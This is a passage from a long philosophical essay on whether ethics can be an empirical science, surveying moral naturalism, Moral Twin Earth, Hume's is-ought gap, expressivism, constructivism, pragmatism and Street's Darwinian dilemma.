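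Railton argues that, in general, a society that discounts a group's interests creates a potential for unrest, which puts pressure on the society to count those interests more fully. The weavers' belief that they were wronged can't explain the whole process, because the trouble began before anyone believed it. Railton cites the revolts against the feudal estates and the movements for religious freedom, the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining. He doesn't claim that progress is inevitable, and he points out that plantation slavery in the Americas arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

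He finds three broad patterns that fit the theory. People have extended their moral obligations from the band to the tribe, the nation and, at least in theory, the species. They have come to justify moral rules more by their effects on human interests than by divine command or codes of honour. They also agreed early on rules against aggression, theft and promise-breaking, which almost everyone can both commit and suffer, but were slow to condemn slavery, caste and the subordination of women, where one side held most of the power.

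The mechanism is believable, but it responds to the power to make trouble as well as to ignored interests. White Southerners who lost their privileges after the American Civil War also mobilised, and won many of those privileges back. Railton grants that other forces can push the opposite way, and even that this mechanism can exclude some interests while including others. An observer must therefore already have a standard of rightness to tell which pressures count as moral learning. Children and future generations can't revolt. Railton says that they depend on other people adopting their interests, but he says little about how that happens.

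His evidence is also not detailed enough to distinguish between similar theories. He admits in a footnote that the historical patterns can't show whether rightness means the greatest total good or also depends on how that good is distributed, which is the question the council with the lorries needed to answer.

Railton accepts that a rational person can have no reason to do what is right, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Joan, who is moving away, may gain nothing by clearing the ditch she shares with a neighbour, yet Railton can say that she morally ought to, because her neighbour's interests count morally whether or not she cares about them. He compares this to logic, where a man with contradictory beliefs about old acquaintances buried in his memory may have no good reason to spend a week finding and correcting them, but the beliefs are still contradictory. Railton thinks we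 would do better to arrange society so that people usually benefit from behaving decently than to look for an argument that would move a scoundrel. Boyd adds that people who are indifferent to others usually lack sympathy and so tend to misjudge how others are faring, though he allows that some con artists may understand people perfectly well.

### Does Hitler's depravity explain anything?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted in 1977 that moral facts explain anything we observe. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, the best explanation of what she sees includes a particle that passed through. When she sees boys tormenting a cat and judges that they are doing wrong, her upbringing and feelings seem enough to explain the judgement, along with what the boys are doing to the cat. She would have made the same judgement whether or not there was any such thing as wrongness.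 If so, her observation is no evidence for it. (Evolutionary debunking arguments extend this reasoning to the origins of our moral feelings.)

Nicholas Sturgeon, a colleague of Boyd's at Cornell, replied that people cite moral facts in explanations all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his best-known example as the claim that we think Hitler was evil because he was. His depravity was a natural feature of his character that led him to act as he did, and his actions lead us to condemn him. Without that depravity, he would not have ordered the murder of millions, so we would not think him depraved.

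Harman's defenders can answer that Hitler's hatred, ambition and lack of pity already explain the murders, and that calling them depraved adds only our disapproval. Railton has a good reply to the first claim. Chemists use valence, roughly the number of bonds an atom can form, to explain why elements combine as they do. Physicists can explain valence by the structure of atoms, but nobody concludes that valence explains nothing. Likewise, if depravity consists of hatred and lack of pity, it explains whatever they explain.

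Sturgeon's example shows that moral facts could explain events if they are natural facts, which is enough to defeat the claim that they can't explain anything. But it doesn't show that they are natural facts. A Nazi could agree about every one of Hitler's traits, call them strength, and explain the murders just as well. Railton (1998) later said, in *Moral explanation and moral objectivity*, that the dispute has many real issues rather than one.

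### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore thought he could rule out every such identification in advance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any proposed definition of "good" in natural terms, such as "good" means "pleasant".
2. Turn it into a question: this is pleasant, but is it good?
3. Compare it with a question about a correct definition: Tom is a bachelor, but is he unmarried? Anyone who understands that question knows the answer, so it is closed.
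4. The question about pleasure is open. A person can understand every word of it and still wonder.
5. So "good" does not mean "pleasant", and since the same thing happens with any other natural property, "good" does not mean any of them.
6. So goodness is not a natural property.

The argument works fairly well up to the fifth step, at least against simple definitions, but the sixth doesn't follow. In 1700 a person could understand the word "water" perfectly without knowing what water was made of. Even if someone had told her about hydrogen and oxygen, whether water was H₂O would have been an open question for her, although water was in fact H₂O. Chemists discovered this identity, which was never part of the word's meaning. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* locates the dispute in Moore's assumption that moral properties can be natural only if moral words have natural definitions that are true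 by meaning alone. Boyd and the other naturalists associated with Cornell reject that assumption.

Sturgeon goes further and argues that naturalists don't need a second name for goodness. If someone asks which natural property goodness is, they can answer "goodness", just as a biologist needn't translate "species" into the language of physics. This answer is consistent but gives researchers little idea of what to measure. Railton does offer definitions, as proposals for improving our concepts. He grants that nobody can prove them and that a critic can always ask whether what they pick out is really good. He thinks we should judge them by whether they make sense of how we use moral words and lead to good empirical theories.

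### Moral Twin Earth

The reply from water raises the problem of what makes "good" refer to one natural property rather than another. Many philosophers think that "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O is what we have been drinking, washing in and talking about. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes and taps contain a liquid that people there call "water", and that looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ, so if a visitor from Earth pointed at a lake and said "That isn't water" while a local said "That is water", both could be right. On Boyd's similar account of "good", the word refers, roughly, to whatever property regulates our use of it.

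Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. In it, people on Earth apply "good" to whatever produces the most happiness overall, and this property regulates their use of the word. People on Moral Twin Earth apply their word "good" only to acts whose principle they could will everyone to follow, and that property regulates their use. The two words otherwise have the same function. Both populations use "good" to judge people and institutions, feel bound to do what they call good, and resent those who don't.

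On Moral Twin Earth, a mob will kill dozens of people unless a judge hangs a man he knows to be innocent. Hanging the man would produce the most happiness. A visitor from Earth says that hanging him would be good. Her host says that it would not be, because nobody could will that judges everywhere hang the innocent when it is useful. If "good" works like "water", both are right, because she means that the hanging has one property and he means that it lacks another. They would then disagree no more than the two people at the lake. But they do seem to disagree, and whether the man is hanged depends on which of them prevails. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the two populations differ in "belief and theory, not meaning", and that "good" therefore doesn't get its reference the way "water" does.

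The example is a problem for a science of ethics as well as for a theory of language. Moral scientists on the two planets could each be right about their own subject and still recommend opposite verdicts to the judge.

Some critics accept that the two speakers don't really disagree, a response that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes. This is less drastic than it sounds, since both speakers may still be stating facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Timothy Williamson, who makes this point in a recent book. But the judge still has to decide what to do, and it doesn't help him to know that each speaker's claim is true in that speaker's own vocabulary.

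In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen argues that Horgan and Timmons overlooked part of Boyd's theory. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if the way people use it tends, over time, to make what they say about that property more nearly true. If the two populations' views converge as they go on reasoning, they were probably talking about the same thing, and Boyd's theory allows for this. If their views never converge, even without bias or bad luck, then at least one population started too far from the truth about goodness or reasons about it unreliably, and it is no longer obvious that their words share a meaning. This seems a fair defence of Boyd, but it makes the reference of "good" depend on how a very long inquiry would turn out. Until that inquiry is finished, neither population can be sure that it is the one getting closer to goodness.

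Janice Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, rejects the use of such examples altogether, because they rely on English speakers' judgements about a language that, by stipulation, they don't speak. Linguists do rely on competent speakers' judgements about their own language. But what a word means is an empirical matter, like a question in biology, and Dowell sees no reason why anyone's armchair reaction to an imaginary foreign word should be evidence about English. She argues that to treat it as evidence, we would have to assume that anyone who can use "good" implicitly knows what would fix its reference in any situation, which is more than learning a language requires. If she is right, Horgan and Timmons's argument fails, and so do arguments that favour rival theories for handling the case better. This would not be a clear win for naturalists, however, because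 she raises the same doubt about reactions to Putnam's story, which helped to make their account of "water" popular.

Even if Dowell is right, naturalists still have to say which property "good" refers to on Earth. Some people here judge acts by their consequences, and others judge them by rights or duties. Both groups have always lived among acts that promote happiness and acts that respect rights, and these are mostly the same acts. The usual cases therefore can't show which property their shared word tracks, or whether it tracks just one.

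### What researchers would have to do

A research programme based on Boyd's view would first test whether human goods support each other. Researchers could follow people for decades to see whether those who gain friends or more control over their work later do better in other ways. They could also test whether schooling or local democracy strengthens the effect, then compare lists of goods by how well each predicts later outcomes. VanderWeele's findings on wealthier countries suggest that these goods don't always rise together with wealth, though a comparison between countries is weak evidence of how goods support each other in one person's life.

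To test Railton's view, historians and sociologists would estimate how far many past societies ignored each group's interests, without looking at whether the group rebelled. They would then check whether the estimates predict unrest, after allowing for each group's ability to organise. They would also need to test rival explanations of the unrest, such as the price of bread or a sudden loss of customary rights. If the theory did well, researchers could use it to examine moral intuitions. Railton says we have grounds for questioning an intuition, however firmly we hold it, if pressures that favour everyone's interests play no real role in explaining it.

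Psychology and social history already include parts of this work under other names, but nobody has turned them into a body of agreed moral findings. Interests are hard to measure because researchers can't interview a fully informed person such as Lonnie-Plus, and Railton notes that giving someone more information may change the interests being measured. He also has to assume that fully informed people would largely agree on whose interest matters more when two people's interests conflict. Evidence is hard to get because researchers can't rerun events such as the French Revolution under different conditions, such as a better harvest. Boyd also warns that class interests distort moral inquiry as they distort the other social sciences.

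The harder problem is what a successful result would establish. Suppose historians showed that societies which ignore people's interests are unstable. A Kantian could accept the finding as good sociology but deny that it bears on what makes an act right. Boyd would not expect a single finding to persuade her. He thinks people should choose between moral realism and its rivals as they should in the philosophy of science, by comparing whole sets of views about knowledge, language and human nature. Such comparisons are slow, and nearly forty years after his essay, philosophers still disagree about which set is better.

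## The case that ethics is not an empirical science

Many philosophers think that all the research Boyd's and Railton's theories call for could succeed without establishing any moral conclusion. These philosophers disagree about much else, including whether there are any moral truths, but most accept an argument that David Hume published in 1740.

### Hume's missing step

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume remarks that writers on morality start by reasoning in the ordinary way about God or human affairs. Then, without warning, they stop telling us what is the case and start telling us what ought to be. He thought that "ought" expressed something new, and that these writers owed their readers an explanation of how it could follow from statements that didn't contain it. The claim that it can't follow is the is–ought gap, or Hume's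 law. (Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought the step impossible or only unexplained.)

Hume also challenged his readers to find the wrongness in a murder. However closely they looked, he said, they would find only motives, passions and thoughts, until they looked into themselves and found a feeling of disapproval. A naturalist can reply that the wrongness may consist of the murderer's motives. The is–ought gap is harder to answer because it is a point about logic.

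### An argument about tea

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior seemed to refute Hume's law, which he had once defended. His premise was that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander should be shot, because an either-or claim is true whenever one half of it is true.

If that either-or claim is a moral claim, Prior has derived a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we can combine it with another non-moral claim, that tea-drinking is not common in England, and deduce that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral claim. So Hume's law seems to fail whichever way we classify the either-or claim.

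Philosophers took decades to explain exactly why Prior's argument doesn't get moral guidance out of facts about tea. The philosopher Gillian Russell gives an explanation in her 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*, and a version of it in her paper *How to Prove Hume's Law*. She keeps every ordinary fact fixed and varies only the moral standards. In her logic, something ought to be the case if it holds in every ideal world, so varying the standards means changing which possible worlds count as ideal. A claim is normative if some such change could turn it from true to false, and a set of premises is descriptive if no such change could turn it from true to false.

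Russell's version of the law is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless their truth guarantees that the conclusion stays true whatever the standards are. The proof is that, without this guarantee, there is some situation where the premises are true and a change of standards would make the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they would stay true after the change. The premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so they don't entail it.

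This deals with both halves of Prior's argument. If tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or claim is true under any standards, so deriving it falls under the exception. The deduction about shooting New Zealanders doesn't start from descriptive premises, because if tea-drinking is not common, the either-or claim is true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, so whether both premises are true depends on the standards. The exception also covers the principle that "ought" implies "can". A doctor can't be in two hospitals at once, so under any standards it is not the case that she ought to be.

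### What the gap leaves open

Russell proves several similar laws by the same method. For example, claims about particular things don't entail claims about everything, and claims about the past don't entail claims about the future. Charles Pigden (2025), who reviewed *Barriers to Entailment*, points out that nobody concludes from this that claims about the future can't be true or false. So the is–ought gap is no reason to think that moral claims can't be true or false.

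Hume's law doesn't refute naturalism. "There is water in the glass" doesn't logically entail "there is H₂O in the glass", although water is H₂O. Similarly, moral properties could be natural properties even if no moral conclusion follows logically from non-moral premises. Pigden's *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989) separates Hume's law from the much stronger claim that moral judgements are made true by special non-natural properties.

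Evidence about means is also unaffected, as Hume accepted. And sometimes everybody accepts the missing moral premise. When researchers found that lead from petrol was damaging children's brains, governments needed the premise that they ought not to let companies poison children to make engines run better. The lead industry disputed the research but didn't defend poisoning children. In such cases, evidence can, for practical purposes, settle what to do.

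Facts might also support a moral conclusion without entailing it, but it is not clear what observation could confirm that conclusion. A doctor who has seen a drug work in a thousand patients can't deduce that it will work in the next one, but she has good reason to expect it to, and she can treat that patient and see what happens. A child's screams might similarly be evidence that his father is doing something wrong. Further observation could confirm that the child was in pain, but we would first need a reason to treat pain as a sign of wrongness, and that reason would be part of an ethical theory.

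### Words that describe and judge

Some philosophers deny that we can sort claims into facts and values. In 1958 the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot gave the example of rudeness. Behaviour is rude, roughly, if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Anyone who agrees that a man did this when he pushed past a queue of pensioners must also agree that he was rude, which is a criticism.

Hilary Putnam argued along the same lines that the word "cruel" both describes and evaluates. The preface to Putnam (2004), *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, presents the book as a rebuttal of the view that facts and values are always separate. A historian can use the word to explain an event, by reporting that a king's cruelty caused a rebellion. The word also carries a judgment, so a mother who hears that her son's teacher is very cruel doesn't need to be told that he is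 a bad teacher.

One reply is that "cruel" combines a description, such as "causes suffering and doesn't mind", with an attitude of disapproval, and that science can establish only the description. Putnam doubted that the two can be separated so neatly, because a person has to understand what is objectionable about the old cases of cruelty to know which new cases to call cruel. For example, a dentist who has stopped noticing her patients' winces fits the description but isn't necessarily cruel.

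Putnam seems right that psychology and history would lose much of their content without such words. Still, people can refuse to use a word if they reject the values that come with it. When a barrister asked Oscar Wilde in court whether a story was blasphemous, Wilde answered that the word was not one of his. Hardly anyone rejects "cruel", so evidence of cruelty persuades nearly everybody. But even people who use the word can disagree about what to do. A couple may agree that letting their baby cry itself to sleep is a little cruel, and still argue about whether to do it.

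### Reasons that resemble numbers

If observation can't reveal moral facts, as non-naturalists believe, people have to discover them by thinking. Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who defended this view in *On What Matters* (2011), imagined someone in a burning hotel who can survive only by jumping into a canal. It is a natural fact that jumping would save her life. The fact that she ought to jump seems to be of a different kind, because she could know everything about the fire, the canal and her own wishes and still ask what she has reason to do. Parfit's argument is close to Moore's open question, but it concerns facts and not only the meanings of words.

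Parfit also imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, though he knows he will hate the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. He has made no factual mistake, but most people think his preference is irrational, and they didn't learn this from an experiment.

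T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher at Harvard, compares ethics to mathematics. We use arithmetic to find out whether there is a prime number between 20 and 25, without worrying about where in the universe numbers are. Scanlon thinks we should likewise settle questions about reasons by thinking carefully about reasons, as long as our answers don't conflict with science. Suppose I say that I have a reason not to press my hand on a piece of metal because it is sharp. In Scanlon's view, I can learn by observation that the metal is sharp, but no observation of the metal could confirm or refute the purely normative truth that its being sharp would be a reason not to press my hand on it.

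This gives evidence a large but limited role. Researchers can find out whether smacking harms children, but we have to work out by reflection whether the harm is a reason against it. The weak point of the comparison with mathematics is that mathematicians can settle most of their disputes with proofs, and moral philosophers have nothing similar. Non-naturalists also have to explain how we came to know facts that have no effect on our senses or brains. Sharon Street has made this problem more pressing with an argument about evolution.

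### Attitudes that obey logic

Expressivists avoid this problem because they don't think moral claims report special facts. They think someone who says that smacking is wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval or a commitment not to smack. The view develops Hume's argument in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that morality, unlike reason alone, moves people to act. Expressivism explains well why we doubt the sincerity of a man who calls smacking wrong and smacks his son without hesitation or regret.

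The obvious objection to expressivism is that people draw conclusions from moral claims, which they couldn't do if those claims only expressed feelings, as a groan does. Suppose a father thinks that smacking his younger son is wrong, and that if it is wrong, so is getting his elder son to do it. He can conclude that getting his elder son to do it is wrong. But the "if" claim doesn't express disapproval of smacking, since someone who approves of smacking could accept it too. So expressivists have to explain why the conclusion follows.

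Allan Gibbard, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, answers by treating moral judgements as a kind of planning. The father's plan can permit or rule out smacking, and it can permit or rule out using his elder son, so there are four possible plans. The judgement that smacking is wrong eliminates the two plans that permit it. The "if" claim eliminates the plan that rules out smacking but permits using the elder son. The only plan left rules out both, so the father has to accept the conclusion.

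Facts fit into the same scheme. A mother who thinks that smacking is wrong if it harms children rejects any combination of facts and plan in which smacking harms children and the plan permits it. If a study convinces her that smacking harms children, she has to reject any plan that permits it. The evidence changes her moral view, but only because she already cared about harm.

Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, has tried to show that expressivists can say almost everything that moral realists say, including that smacking would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. On Blackburn's view, someone who says this is expressing disapproval of smacking, even in societies where people approve of it. Gibbard even titled a lecture *Evolving Moral Knowledge*. Critics suspect that expressivists aren't entitled to this realist language. If a sadist has all his facts right and his plans are consistent,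 Gibbard and Blackburn will condemn him as strongly as anyone, but they can't point to a fact that he has missed.

### Truths that come from a procedure

Constructivists hold that moral truths exist but depend on what people would accept from a certain standpoint or through a certain procedure. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents, religion or idea of a good life. Without this knowledge, they couldn't favour themselves. This approach to fairness is attractive because it doesn't rely on mysterious facts or a poll of people's existing prejudices.

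Evidence matters a great deal to Rawls's choosers, who know the general facts of economics and psychology. If high taxes would leave the poorest people worse off, for example, they would take that into account. But evidence doesn't determine how to design the procedure. Rawls meant it for a society's basic institutions, but the town with the lorries is a simpler case. Suppose that Ann, Bill and Carla don't know which of them lives on which street. If they treat each street as equally likely, their expected well-being is 7 if every lorry goes down one street and 6 if the lorries are spread evenly. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people should choose in this way, so they would send every lorry down one street for the higher average. Rawls thought they should protect themselves against the worst result, so they would spread the lorries. Both used a veil of ignorance, and the town couldn't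 decide which version to use by learning more about the lorries.

Other constructivists start from the standpoint of anyone who acts. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must also value the humanity in herself and in other people. If her argument works, even a gangster is committed to morality. Street thinks that it fails, and that a person's reasons depend on the values that person already holds. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people, would have reason to do it. On Street's view, psychologists could learn a lot about what someone has reason to do by studying that person's values, but their findings about Caligula wouldn't apply to anyone else.

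### Morality as a mistake

Error theorists agree with moral realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but they think there are no moral facts. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that a moral fact would have to give everyone a reason to act, whatever they wanted, and that nothing else we know of is like that. Richard Joyce compares "morally wrong" to the Polynesian word "tapu", which implies a kind of pollution. An anthropologist can learn which things people call tapu without believing that anything is tapu.

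An error theorist could accept Curry's survey of 60 societies as excellent science, but would regard it as a study of a widespread mistake. Evidence can explain why people moralise and what happens when they stop. It can also help them design rules to live by, which Mackie discussed at length. Joyce suggests that we might keep moral talk as a useful fiction, much as a man may motivate himself to exercise by telling himself he must do fifty sit-ups, though he knows nothing terrible will happen if he does forty-nine.

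One objection to Mackie's argument is that it may also rule out reasons for belief. Fossils seem to give everyone a reason to believe in evolution, including people who would rather not believe in it. If there can't be reasons that apply to us whatever we want, it is hard to see how there could be such reasons to accept a scientific theory, or Mackie's own. Many people are also more certain that it is wrong to torture a child for fun than they are of any premise about what kinds of facts could exist.

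### Ethics without a theory

The British philosophers Bernard Williams and Jonathan Dancy questioned ethical theory itself. Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that moral philosophers try to reduce ethical life to a few general ideas, such as duty or welfare, and have no good reason to expect it to be so simple. In science, we prefer a theory that explains more with less because we are trying to describe a world that exists independently of us, but Williams didn't think ethics had a similar aim.

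Dancy's view, called particularism, is that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, I may have no reason to return it to you. A defender of principles will say the true principle is about returning things to their rightful owners. Dancy expects that principle to fail in new cases too, and he thinks a good person needs judgement more than rules.

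Particularists need plenty of evidence, but mostly about the particular case they are judging. A mother would learn less from an average across 19,000 children than from watching how her own son reacts. Sophie Grace Chappell, of the Open University, makes a broader case in *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*. She thinks that philosophers who fit theories to "moral data" are imitating an oversimplified picture of science, since scientists also measure things, invent vaccines and explain single events such as the Wall Street Crash. She accepts harm and benefit as evidence in ethics, and points out that Aristotle and Kant did too, so accepting them doesn't make anyone a consequentialist. She also wants philosophers to listen to first-person accounts. If slave owners say that slavery did their slaves no real harm, the slaves are uniquely placed to contradict them.

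This is a good corrective, but first-person accounts sometimes conflict, and then people need a way to decide between them. Particularism also makes it unclear how people learn from moral experience, since what matters in one case may not matter in the next. Dancy can say that people learn to judge cases as they learn to judge paintings, but a council that has to treat thousands of families alike will want a rule.

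### Experiments in living

Pragmatists take a middle position. They don't expect to deduce an "ought" from facts, but they think people can try out a way of living and find it unsatisfactory. Elizabeth Anderson's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that John Dewey treated a value judgement as a prediction that if we act in a certain way, certain things will follow and we will value them. For example, a woman who loves ice cream discovers that it gives her a stomach ache. She tries a lactose-free kind, likes it as much and stops buying the other. She has tested a judgement about what is good for her and changed what she wants as a result.

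Critics object that this tests only means, and that Dewey needed some final end to judge them by. Dewey replied, as Edel did after him, that people revise ends as well. Suppose someone walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch with only a narrow log across it, and sees a hungry-looking bear on the other side. She gives up on the lake rather than look for a better way across, because it no longer seems worth reaching. Her decision still relies on another value, her wish not to be hurt. Dewey accepted that we always have to take some values for granted while we examine others, but he thought we could examine any of them at some point. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, adds that Dewey considered value judgements true or false in a practical sense without believing in special moral facts.

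Anderson applies the idea to slavery. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of one of her lectures, recalls John Newton, a devout man who took part in the slave trade without scruples. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Most of us think that Newton and his society learned something. *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (Anderson, 2013) asks how we can know this without assuming that our present beliefs are right. Her answer in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023) is to look at how the change came about. If people changed their minds because they corrected a bias or tried a new way of living, we have reason to think that they made progress.

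Emancipation provided several such trials. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each experimented with systems of free labour after slavery ended. Many white abolitionists had worked out in advance what freedom should mean for the people they wanted to free. The freed people contested the terms, and in all three countries they gained more freedom than those abolitionists' arguments would have given them. They also partly corrected others' racist beliefs about them. This is a better example of moral learning than most, because the abolitionists already opposed slavery and still had something to learn from what happened.

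But people have to agree on what counts as failure. Jamaica's sugar production fell sharply after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own plots. Planters called this a failure, but to a family with its own land for the first time it may have looked like success. We can't settle the disagreement by Dewey's standard, whether a change solves the problem that people faced, because the planters and the freed people had different problems.

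Anderson would reply that everyone affected must help to design and interpret the experiment, because otherwise the biases of powerful people go uncorrected. That is partly a point about good method. A drug trial in which only the manufacturer could report side effects would be bad science. But a drug trial isn't meant to show whose health matters. Many planters denied that the freed people's wishes mattered as much as their own. To overrule them, we need the premise that those wishes mattered equally, and the experiment can't establish it. Many experiments also affect animals and babies, who can't help to design or interpret them, so somebody has to speak for them.

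A reader commenting on Chappell's essay pointed out that medicine has an advantage here. A doctor who took a plague vaccine back to the 1300s would soon convince people, because they would see their families survive. Moral experiments seldom convince people so easily. Scotland and Wales are now trying one by banning smacking. A parent who opposes the ban may judge it by how many families have to deal with the police, and a psychologist by how the children behave ten years later. Someone who believes children have a right not to be hit may call the ban a success even if neither of these improves.

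## Whether moral judgements can serve as evidence

People who assess the smacking ban by different standards each rely on a moral judgement about what matters. Moral philosophers also rely on such judgements when they test a theory. If a theory implies that a judge should hang an innocent man to calm a mob, and nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, philosophers count that against the theory. Such judgements are the nearest thing ethics has to data. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever because the fever causes it, but it is much less clear what causes moral judgements, or whether those causes have anything to do with right and wrong.

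### Fitting principles to cases

The usual way to use moral judgements as evidence is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit each other. Suppose she starts with the principle that one should always save as many lives as possible. This fits her judgement that a lifeguard should swim to five drowning strangers rather than to one. Then she imagines standing on a footbridge while a runaway trolley heads for five workmen. She can save them only by pushing a very large stranger into its path, which would kill him. Like most people, she thinks this would be wrong, so she adds that one must never kill anyone to save others.

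Next she imagines that she is driving the trolley and can steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. Most people think she may do this, and she agrees, although her new rule forbids it. So she revises the rule to forbid only using someone's body as a means of saving others. Stopping the trolley on the main track requires the stranger's body, but steering it away would save the five even if the side track were empty.

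She could also have kept her original principle and given up her judgement about the footbridge. The method doesn't determine which to keep, so she has to go by how confident she is in each.

A scientist fitting a curve to her measurements makes similar choices, and may discard a point that lies far from the rest. But she can look for a loose cable or repeat the measurement with another instrument. The woman on the footbridge can check her judgement only against her other judgements and whatever facts she knows. Scientists rely on their theories too, as Boyd pointed out, but those theories have to predict new readings, which can contradict what the scientists believe.

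Reflective equilibrium may therefore only make people's existing views more consistent. A thoughtful slave owner could have made his principles and judgements fit each other very well. Defenders of the method answer that he should also have considered rival theories and everything known about history and psychology, including evidence that his slaves were as intelligent as he was. Doing so would have made his position harder to hold, but perhaps not impossible. Scanlon thinks that reflective equilibrium is the only defensible method and that the apparent alternatives are illusory. If he is right, moral conclusions depend heavily on the quality of the judgements people start with.

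### Harm as evidence

Chappell prefers not to start from intuitions. She thinks philosophers' accounts of them are either implausible, because they describe a special faculty that delivers moral knowledge, or trivial, because they count any unsystematic belief we hold on reflection as an intuition. Her list of ethical evidence includes harm and benefit, first-person stories, and epiphanies, in which the value of something strikes us much as beauty does.

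Harm has an advantage as evidence because people who disagree about what is right can often agree about who got hurt. But a commenter on Chappell's essay pointed out that in some disputes each side says the other's policy harms it, and suggested that we then have to appeal to general moral principles beyond "don't harm". Using harm as evidence also requires the judgement that harm counts against an act, though hardly anyone rejects that judgement.

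Epiphanies are less of an alternative to intuitions. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tom Hurka asked how being struck by a value differs from having an intuition. He noted that people who talk of intuitions usually admit that intuitions can be wrong, whereas saying that one is "presented with" a value suggests that the value must really be there.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that if moral realism is true, we have little reason to trust any of our moral judgements. Moral realism here is the view that some things are good or right independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including our desires and our judgements about what we have reason to do.

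Her premise is that natural selection had an enormous influence on those attitudes. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could conceivably have thought the opposite, but ancestors who attacked their children and repaid help with harm would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

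Street thinks natural selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, and that these tendencies influenced what people came to believe on reflection. She doesn't suppose that people inherit the beliefs themselves, such as the belief that they ought to return favours. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's babies, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Her conclusion depends on this evolutionary story being roughly right, and she admits that the story is speculative.

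A realist then has to say how selection is related to moral truth. Street argues that if there is no relation, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda, lets the wind and tides decide the course, and could get there only by luck. People could have valued so many other things that it would be an astonishing coincidence if selection had pushed us towards the truth, so most of our value judgements would probably be false.

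The realist may answer that we can guide our values towards the truth, because we reflect on them and change them. Street agrees that we reflect on and change our values, but says we do so by testing some value judgements against others, as in reflective equilibrium. If all these judgements are contaminated, we are sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

Alternatively, the realist can say that natural selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Parfit suggested that it favoured our ability to respond to reasons just as it favoured the giraffe's long neck. This is a biological hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. In her view, value judgements helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and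 therefore left more descendants.

This explanation is simpler, since it needs only the judgements and their effects, not moral truths. It is also clearer, because we know why overlooking a predator was dangerous, but not why overlooking a moral truth would have been. And it covers more cases. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. That makes sense if the tendency helped our ancestors reproduce, but a realist who thinks outsiders matter equally can't explain it as the recognition of a truth.

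### Replies to the dilemma

Naturalists might answer that if goodness consists in meeting human needs, as Boyd thinks, or in cooperation, selection could have made us good at recognising it, as it made us good at recognising cliffs. Street replies that the same problem arises when naturalists try to find out which natural fact goodness is, because they do so by consulting moral judgements, such as the judgement that Hitler was depraved. Selection influenced those judgements too, and it is hard to see how knowing which natural fact goodness is would have helped anyone survive.

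Her argument doesn't apply to naturalist views that let the answer depend on our attitudes, but she doesn't count those views as realist. She includes Railton's account of a person's good among them. On his account, if Lonnie's better-informed self wanted something other than clear fluids, that would be good for Lonnie instead.

The philosopher David Enoch later offered a third-factor account, in which survival explains both our moral judgements and the moral truths. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led us to value things that promote survival, and those things are often good because they promote it. Our judgements would then often be true without much of a coincidence, even if our ancestors never detected moral truths.

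Street objects that such accounts assume a value judgement of the kind in doubt. Realists answer that we can't defend eyesight either without relying on things we have learned by seeing. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a defence of morality that assumes nothing, but the two cases differ. Biologists who studied our eyes could have found them unreliable, and did find that they miss ultraviolet light. By contrast, intelligent ants could use Enoch's argument to support almost any values selection had given them. They could assume that dying for the nest is good, note that selection led them to think so, and conclude that their judgement was reliable.

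Another reply is that evolution also gave us the ability to do mathematics and science. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) raises this against crude evolutionary arguments, since anyone who uses scientific findings to discredit morality has to trust science. The usual answer is that arithmetic had to be true to be useful. An ancestor who saw three lions enter a cave and two leave, and concluded that the cave was empty, might have been killed by the third. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane objects that the remaining lion explains the danger without any appeal to truths about numbers. If he is right, realists about mathematics may have the same problem as realists about morality.

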